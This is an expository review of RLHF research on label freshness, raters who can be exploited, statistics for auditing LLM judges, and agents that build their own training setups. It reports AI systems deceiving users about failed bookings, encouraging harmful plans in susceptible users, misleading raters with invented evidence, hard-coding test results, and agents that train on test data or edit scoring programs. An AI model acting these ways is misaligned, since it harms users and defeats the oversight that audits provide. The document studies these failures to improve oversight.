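About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected crowdworkers' comparisons of the latest policy's answers and added them to the earlier comparisons before retraining. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to one trained on fixed data. However, the refreshed models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter models, using the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons for each. One model used only comparisons collected early in the project, mostly of answers from models without reinforcement learning. The other used equal parts of this early data, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons from the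 weekly refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

This evidence is unusually direct because people supplied both the training labels and the final judgement. But only a third of the mixture came from refreshed policies, and the mixture was also more varied and contained better answers. The experiment therefore supports the collection procedure as a whole but cannot isolate the effect of freshness. It also covered only helpfulness, with one run of each kind.

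The reward model was still unreliable on the newest answers after refreshing. The final version agreed with people on 74% of the early comparisons, 70% of those with selected answers and 67% of those from the refreshed policies. As the answers improve, the differences between them become harder to detect. Crowdworkers' ratings of the refreshed policies also did not match the reward models' predictions.

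Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), separated the age of labels from their number more cleanly, using a gold model instead of people to provide the labels. They ran four rounds on a small language model, with labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. In one version, each reward model learned only from the latest round's labels, so the fourth had no more training data than the first. Each policy started again from the original model. The first round's policies fell below a gold score of zero once their KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth round's stayed above it. The difference comes from which answers the labels covered, although it took three earlier rounds to produce those answers.

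Keeping all the labels from every round worked better still. Even then, gains levelled off after three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Later batches of labels therefore helped less than the first, contrary to the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' estimate.

The largest claim for fresh labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated human choices from a much larger reward model, which had itself learned from real human feedback. They compared four procedures by the number of labels each one used:

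| Procedure | When the labels arrive |
|---|---|
| Offline | All on the starting policy's answers |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels, retrain the reward model and policy from their starting points, then label the new policy's answers |
| Online | After every 64 labels, adjust both models slightly |
| Online with exploration | As above, but a measure of the reward model's uncertainty guides which answers to compare |

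The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline procedure's result with 200,000. This tenfold saving overstates what fresh labels alone would achieve, because the method also changes the update rule and selects informative comparisons. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million labels. They report that periodic refreshing helps more as the interval shrinks, though shorter intervals require training new models more often.

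### Where fresh labels did not help

In another version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, each round continued from the previous round's policy, and fresh labels did not rescue a policy that had already gone wrong. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of combining labels, the policy improved steadily when every round restarted from the original model. Long optimisation had made the policy's answers less varied, so later training had little variety to learn from. A team that refreshes its labels may therefore also need to discard the policy trained on the old ones.

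Frequent updates can be unstable too. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though labels kept arriving. Their policy trains on the predicted probability that an answer beats the alternative, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it, but gave worse results.

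Some models learn more from other models' answers than from their own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using either answer pairs from an existing public collection or pairs the model had just written. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against reference answers.

| Model | Before this round | After existing pairs | After fresh pairs |
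|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on existing pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own answers only later. Zephyr's reversal fits this account. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly reports that an untuned Mistral model learned more from a much stronger model's answers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites evidence that relying too heavily on a model's own answers can destabilise training.

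These results are weak evidence against using fresh labels to check the reward. They concern which answers are most useful for training, and they compare fresh pairs with other models' writing rather than with the policy's own old outputs. If Phi-2 has started to invent references, comparisons of a stronger model's accurate answers may improve its writing but will not show whether its reward model gives invented references high scores. A team could train on the stronger model's answers and still have people judge a sample of Phi-2's.

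In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model learned alongside one policy could fail to train a new policy from scratch. The learned reward had worked for the original policy without capturing the intended behaviour. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and on the mix of behaviour in its training data. They therefore recommend testing a learned reward by training new policies on it.

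*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies that test to faulty rewards corrected with feedback. New policies reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. In the glucose task, however, performance fell when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had covered. The paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair, which limits how long a team can rely on a corrected reward before collecting more feedback.

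## Experiments: training that exploits the people who give feedback

Fresh labels can correct a reward model that has fallen behind the policy if people judge the new outputs correctly. In 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to grasp an object by having people choose between video clips of its attempts. According to OpenAI, the robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More comparisons of such clips would have strengthened this behaviour, because the evaluators preferred clips in which the grasp looked successful. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

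The lines helped because they supplied the one piece of information the evaluators lacked. People also approve bad work when they have too little time or skill to find the fault, or when they want something different from what the designers want. More information doesn't help when a rater already recognises an answer as flattery and likes it anyway.

### Facts the rater cannot see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues built a version of the robot's problem for chatbots. A user asks an assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. A language model played the users, and its ratings of the conversations were the reward.

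The simulated users tended to give the assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lower ratings when it mentioned the booking error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. Williams and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to catch, because a user who gives up on the trip may not discover the problem, as a user expecting a ticket eventually would.

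The obvious repair is to show raters the tool's error message, but it matters where the extra information comes from. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which deals with raters who see only part of what a model does, describes a model that answers a question and secretly edits a file to make the answer appear true. A rater who opens the file will see support for the answer, so the rater also needs a record of the edit, kept by software that the model cannot change.

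The model's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute for such a record. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on simulated therapy conversations reason in a hidden scratchpad, where it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Training had not rewarded the scratchpad, and a rater who read it would have seen what looked like a sincere defence of bad advice.

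### Raters who want something else

In those therapy conversations, users could see everything relevant. They described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rated the assistant well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than feedback tampering, because the assistant exploits how users already rate without lastingly changing the users.

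In the next experiment, only some of the users were susceptible. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users made their own decisions and did not reward harmful support. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the profiles did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

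The safeguards did poorly. Mixing standard safety data into training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. A team relying on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer. Filtering with GPT-4o-mini often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the filter could recognise and remove flagrant cases, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

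The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that most people rate this way. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small and old by current standards.

Evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model at Meta to attract the heart reactions that users of the company's chatbot can add to replies. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand. One reward model was trained to predict the hearts, and two others, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

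| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Effect on the annotator-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small fall in helpfulness; safety fell |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall in helpfulness; safety fell by a similar amount |

The model's tone became more bubbly, and when the hearts reward dominated, it repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the reward favoured farewells. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The reward model predicted hearts accurately, but hearts were only part of what Meta wanted. The hearts reward also counted against proper refusals, because people seldom give a refusal a heart.

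A subtler way to exploit evaluators is to agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the preference data that Anthropic published from Bai and colleagues' project. Evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising answers against models of such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects sycophancy with overoptimisation and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 as its example.

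Training can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.41/β). A model that chose the agreeable answer half the time before training will choose it 60% of the time afterwards if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification formally and derives a correction to the reward that penalises unwarranted agreement.

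One response is to collect ratings from people who are neither the users nor affected by the answer. Williams and colleagues argue that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They note an exception when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as in Bai and colleagues' project. The preference for agreement also came from that project, so it may partly reflect people grading replies to their own opinions.

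None of these studies directly compared independent raters with users. The closest evidence is Meta's, where the annotator-based scores showed a loss that the hearts did not, although those scores came from reward models rather than people reading the new replies. Han and colleagues also fairly object that annotators following a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities. Users are better judges of whether an answer suited them, but they may not be good judges of whether it was true or safe.

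### Too little time or skill

Raters with no stake in an answer can still be wrong about it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired such raters and paid them more for correct verdicts. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each choice, with the story in front of them. In the second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

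The rewards used in training imitated human judgement in different ways. For the story questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward required a program to pass only the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

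| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Real accuracy hardly moved; for the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points. Raters still used the full three minutes on stories after training and spent slightly longer on programs, so they had not become lazier. The outputs had become harder to fault. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence. Programs were more tangled, so raters relied more on tests. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's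 tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of those, and its errors were easier to catch.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Most of the effect therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the story experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story experiment had withheld the facts from the model as well as from its judge. (Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users.) The code cut each story from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. The model could seldom find the right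 answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the model could raise its reward mainly by making its argument sound better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so truncation alone cannot explain it.

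*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long text. The second point has some force, because a 5,000-token story takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and the raters had three minutes. But developers who can supply the story would normally do so, and the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice. The story results are better evidence of what training does when the reward is calculated without the facts than of what standard training does.

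Two findings survive the critique. Nobody has shown that the human measurements were wrong, and people with the whole story available did approve more of the wrong answers. The programming result also holds up better. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

More time and skill should help, since the benchmark's answer key comes from groups of people who worked without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary time or skill, so their experiment cannot show how much more of each would be enough.

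### From persuasion to rating

Both 2024 studies used models far weaker than today's. The best recent evidence on how newer models influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford that tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People discussed a policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

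The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, they raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems say. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

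These results do not show how often raters make mistakes. The participants gave opinions on policy rather than judging whether answers were correct, and nobody paid them to find mistakes. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas a model in training learns whatever raises its reward. A rater checking a sum or running a program has evidence that someone discussing immigration may not have.

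The more transferable finding is that participants' sense of whether a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Raters who judge truth by how honest an answer seems are therefore relying on a very weak signal. Shorter answers would leave fewer claims to check, but a length limit may also remove useful detail.

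Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect training, because a rating enters the data within minutes and isn't corrected if the rater later has second thoughts.

### Help from another AI

A rater who lacks time or skill could use an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues list several methods: splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques, and having models debate in front of the rater. They note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. The case for AI-assisted review is therefore weakest for the errors that training for human approval produces.

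Raters' unapproved use of language models is already a problem. While selecting raters for the programming task, Wen and colleagues removed people who submitted evaluations in the style of ChatGPT, and they disabled copying so that raters could not paste programs into ChatGPT. A project that pays for human labels without such precautions may receive a language model's judgments instead.

Giving raters an official AI assistant may restore the dependence on AI that human feedback was meant to remove, depending on how raters use it. Suppose a rater working alone misses 48% of wrong programs, about the rate after training in the experiment, and an assistant misses 40%. If either can reject a program and their errors are independent, together they miss 19%. If the assistant misses only programs that the rater would also miss, together they miss 40%, and the rater adds nothing. Now suppose the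 policy learns to write errors that the assistant overlooks, and its miss rate rises to 90%. If the rater still checks as carefully as before, together they miss at most 48%. If the rater has come to follow the assistant, they miss 90%, and the reward again depends on an AI's judgement.

It is hard to make the rater independent of the assistant. In Zhou's experiments, well-presented mistakes fooled judges from several model families, so the same mistakes may fool both the assistant and the rater.

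The form of the help matters more than who supplies it. If an assistant claims that a program fails on an empty list, the rater can test the claim by running the program on one. Checkable claims like this can add justified rejections. If the assistant reports that it found no errors, the rater has no specific test to run and has to trust it. A rater who checks only the problems that a good critic raises will still miss the ones it leaves out. Raters could record their own verdict before they read the assistant's comments, much as Zhou's judge had to answer first, though none of these studies tested this with people.

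A team can measure the dependence by showing raters wrong outputs that the assistant has passed as correct, with and without its comments. If raters catch fewer of them with the comments, they are relying on the assistant instead of their own judgement. The wrong outputs should come from the current policy, and experts should confirm the faults. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It could spot flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance on the errors produced by Wen and colleagues' own training.

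## Statistics: how many human checks are needed, and which outputs to check

Even raters who never make a mistake can read only a small part of a training run's output. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 small runs in which models practised programming, producing more than 19.3 million outputs, about 59,000 per run. At three minutes per output, one person would need about 3,000 hours to read a single run. An automatic judge therefore has to score nearly every output, and people can measure how wrong it is.

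*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot reveal how much of its preference reflects quality and how much reflects presentation style, so any method that separates the two using only those comparisons relies on an assumption. Even a few human labels help. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), scores corrected using 20 to 320 labelled items consistently beat the raw ones.

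### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap verdicts with a few human ones. The judge scores all N outputs, and people score a random sample of n. The estimate of the true average is

judge's mean over all N outputs + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the n audited outputs

The second term corrects for the judge's bias. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

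√(s_d²/n + s_f²/N)

where s_d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences and s_f is that of the judge's scores.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit of 200, it passes 180 (90%) and people pass 156 (78%). The human pass rate is 12 points lower, so we subtract 12 points from the judge's 90% to get an estimate of 78%. If every disagreement is a false pass by the judge, the human score minus the judge's score is −1 for 24 outputs and 0 for the rest. The standard error is then about 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 73.5% to 82.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so running the judge on a million outputs would barely narrow the interval.

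The human labels alone would also give 78%, but with a standard error of 2.9 points. People would have to label about 320 outputs to match the precision of the combined estimate. This advantage disappears if the judge makes errors in both directions. If it wrongly passes 18% of outputs and wrongly fails 6%, both averages stay the same, but the standard error rises to 3.4 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a setting that moves the estimate towards the human-only estimate when the judge is inaccurate.

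### When the correction goes out of date

The estimate assumes that the audited outputs come from the same source as the rest, but training keeps changing the source. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula that tolerates some change:

accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of right answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the example, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 10/22, and the formula again gives 78%. The table shows what happens if a team keeps using that audit after the policy has changed.

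| Situation | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy | Prediction-powered estimate, old audit | Lee and colleagues' formula, old audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the audit | 90% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| The policy makes more mistakes, and the judge's error rates stay the same | 82% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| The policy makes more mistakes, and the judge now passes 90% of them | 96% | 60% | 84% | 91% |

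The formula works in the second row because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay fixed. In the third row the error rates change, and the correction makes a policy that got much worse look much better. This kind of change occurred in Zhou's experiments, where the policy's wrong answers became more persuasive to the same judge. Only human labels on the new outputs can reveal such a change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because the same correction may not suit both. This problem applies to comparing a policy before and after an update.

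Editing the judge's prompt can also invalidate an audit. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the prompt. A skew towards "yes" inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge was still unreliable on individual answers.

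Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge measures accuracy better than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge that errs equally often on right and wrong answers has to be correct more than about 85% of the time. Just above that threshold, it helps only when the policy's accuracy is near 50%, while better judges help over a wider range. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena's human votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. When outputs are hard to judge, a team may measure accuracy more precisely with human labels alone, although it still needs the judge to score outputs for training.

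### What an average can hide

A judge can have no bias on average and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose it overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10, and the policy writes equal numbers of each. The mean human-minus-judge difference is zero, yet training pushes the policy towards long answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects for many groups at once, including answers from the judge's own model family. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can allow for different error rates in different kinds of output. Correcting for more groups takes more labels. If 200 labels are split evenly across ten groups, each group gets 20, and the standard error within each group is about 7 points in the running example.

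Rare exploits are even harder to see in an average. If 1% of outputs contain one, they can move the average by at most 1 point, less than half the standard error of the 200-output audit. To find such an exploit, someone has to read one of those outputs and recognise the problem. If a share r of outputs contains the exploit, the probability that n random checks include none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Share of outputs with the exploit | Chance that 100 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
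|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Reviewers could therefore find no exploit in 100 checks even if nearly 3% of outputs contained one. The table also assumes that reviewers always recognise the exploit. If they miss it half the time, as raters missed persuasive mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiments, they need 598 checks instead of 299.

A fault in 1% of outputs is worth this effort because training can amplify it. On a problem that the policy cannot solve honestly, an exploit may be the only output that earns a reward. Under the idealised update of He and colleagues with β = 1, the exploit's share of the answers to that problem would rise from 1% to 60% in five steps. Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one programming task. Among programs that passed only the visible example tests, honest but wrong attempts were fairly common at first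 and clear hard-coding of the expected results was much rarer, but the hard-coding eventually dominated.

### Random and targeted checks

Reviewers can find exploits faster by looking where they expect them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain an exploit, and 80 of those are among the 500 outputs with the highest reward. Fifty random checks have about a 40% chance of including an exploit, while fifty checks among the top 500 are almost certain to include one. But reviewers who check only the top 500 will find exploits in about 16% of the outputs they read, and they can't infer the overall rate of 1% from that sample alone.

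| Outputs that people read | What this finds well | What it tends to miss | Unbiased estimate for all outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | The judge's overall error | Rare faults, unless the sample is large | Yes |
| Those with the highest reward | Exploits that the reward favours most | Good work with a low score | No |
| Those on which graders disagree | Errors peculiar to one grader | Errors that all the graders share | No |
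| A sample with known, unequal chances of selection | Suspicious outputs, with some coverage of the rest | Rare faults outside the suspicious group | Yes, after weighting |

Checking only the answers that judges disagree on can miss many errors. With Zhou's panel of judges, it would have missed more than half of the wrong answers.

The method in the last row of the table gives every output some chance of selection. If a team reads one in five of the top 500 outputs and one in a hundred of the others, it counts each fault in the first group five times and each fault in the second a hundred times. The weighted total is right on average but noisy, because a single fault found in the second group adds 100 to the estimate.

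In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to question simulated patients. A separate copy of the same base model, Qwen3-8B, judged each turn on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. The researchers targeted their checks at high-reward transcripts, reading about 50 a day. Early in training, they found the model repeating empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information. They adjusted the reward's weights and penalties so that a kind, safe answer with poor reasoning could not earn a high total, and they report that later reviews confirmed the improvement.

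If a fault appeared in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 50 a day would have missed it on about 60% of days. Reading the high-reward transcripts was therefore a sensible way to look for hacking, but it could not show how common the fault was or how accurate the judge was overall. Lai and colleagues also read some low-reward dialogues and compared the judge with two physicians on 40 cases. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' was only about 0.24. That is weak support for a reward that shaped the whole run, though they present it as support for the judge.

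Their test of the safety penalty recorded too few violations to rule out chance as the cause of the difference it found. On 500 test cases, the rate of safety violations was 0.8% with the penalty and 1.8% without it, or about four cases against nine. Their automatic evaluator, rather than physicians, counted the violations.

### Why an audit set wears out

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the audited data, which is no longer true once a team uses the audit results to change the judge.

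Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a rubric, and the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 80% under every version. On an audit set of 200 outputs, each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show about 85% agreement. The team adopts that version and believes it has gained five points, but a fresh sample would show agreement of about 80%.

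Repairing the judge causes the same problem more slowly. If an audit turns up answers with invented references, the team can add a criterion against them, and the judge will then do better on those same answers. It may still reward invented drug doses, because the set contained no such answers. Since repairs target only the faults found in the set, the measured error falls faster than the true error. The set also becomes outdated because its outputs come from an earlier policy.

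Using separate labels for training and auditing avoids some of this wear but costs more. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that splitting a small set of labels, with one part to train a predictor and the other to correct it, is less efficient than their method, which uses the labels for both. Their efficiency gain applies to measuring a fixed population. In a training run, optimisation also pushes the policy to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so a separate audit is worth some lost efficiency. The team can recover part of that loss by moving old audit labels into the training data once it has drawn a new audit set.

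### Predicting when hacking will begin

A forecast of when hacking will spread could help a team decide when to check most closely. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half of sampled outputs are hacks. Their models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, could cheat at programming problems by replacing the test function or hard-coding answers to the visible examples.

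The rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking set in. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. SimHack therefore simulates training. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other output. It learns from earlier runs how a reward for a hack on one problem changes behaviour on the others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast eight new training recipes for the larger one. The typical forecast missed the median onset by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Forecasts made by running each recipe five times were worse, with a 23.5% error and a correlation of 0.67. The onset tended to come earlier when a recipe used more attempts per problem or ordered the problems from easy to hard. When the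 researchers used SimHack to choose the order, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

The method requires reference runs in which software has already labelled the hacks, so it cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has identified. A warning about the halfway point also comes late for a human check. A team could use the forecast to schedule larger samples well before that point, and keep checking random outputs for unfamiliar faults.

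### A checking schedule

One workable schedule is to draw a fresh random sample of outputs after every substantial update to the policy, the judge or the rubric. Software that the policy cannot influence should select the outputs, and people should label them without seeing the judge's scores. These labels are only for auditing. A second batch, which can concentrate on high rewards and disagreements, provides training corrections.

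The sample size needed depends on how large a change it has to detect. If a judge's agreement falls from 80% to 51.9%, as happened in an experiment with AI agents that build their own training or scoring setup, 50 labels will normally be enough to detect it. For a fall from 80% to 77%, about 1,400 labels before and 1,400 after would only reduce the margin of error to the size of the fall.

The team should also set a limit on disagreement before seeing any results. Suppose it decides to pause if the judge wrongly passes more than 15% of outputs. The audit of 200 found 12%, but the confidence interval reaches 16.5%, so the judge may be over the limit. With about 450 labels and the same 12%, the top of the interval would be 15%. The team must therefore decide in advance whether an unclear result means pausing, continuing or collecting more labels. Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If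 each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 audits is 64%, so a reasonable first response to an alarm is to check a larger second sample.

Between audits, the team can monitor the judge's verdicts against an adjusted limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to convert a limit α on true failures into a limit on the failures that the judge flags:

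α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good outputs that it flags. If these are 80% and 2%, a 5% limit on real failures becomes a 5.9% limit on flags. The conversion requires new labels whenever the judge's error rates may have changed, because a policy that learns to hide its failures will be flagged less often.

One named person should be able to stop the run when an audit result breaches the limit, without the agreement of the people whose results depend on continuing. Training should also wait until the audit is finished. Otherwise the policy keeps learning from the disputed reward while people are labelling, and their labels end up describing an older policy.

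## Experiments: AI agents that build their own training or scoring setup

A checking schedule protects a training run only while the system being checked cannot edit the sample, the labels or the limit. This is harder to ensure when the training team hands its work to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, search the web and edit files over many steps. The agent may choose the data, the method and sometimes the grader.

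### Agents that train another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, trained only to predict text, and ten hours on one graphics processor to raise its score on a target benchmark as high as they could. The agents received no starter code or training data. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical advice. Agents could use any data or method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. An LLM judge read the code from each run, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

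In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. The versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Rank and colleagues expect that a model could reach around 30% just by learning to follow instructions and format its answers. Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software tools. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for many uses at once.

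Nearly all the agents trained their models to imitate worked examples. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and their rewards were simple checks of the final answer. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents choose training data than about how they design rewards.

The agents often chose illegitimate training data. In an audit of the newer agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material, across five agents. Some agents loaded the test set directly. Others copied test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, or studied which questions the model got wrong and wrote training data to match. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. In an earlier round with simpler instructions, an agent edited the scoring program, which is tampering in the strict sense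 used by Everitt and colleagues.

Other agents had the same opportunities to break the rules but followed them. One Claude agent noticed that the finished version of its model was already good at calling tools, reread its instructions and went back to the base version. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not flagged in any run. Some violations may have come from forgetting. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. It later did so, after several failed attempts, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

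Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest from this that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, so ability alone does not explain the difference.

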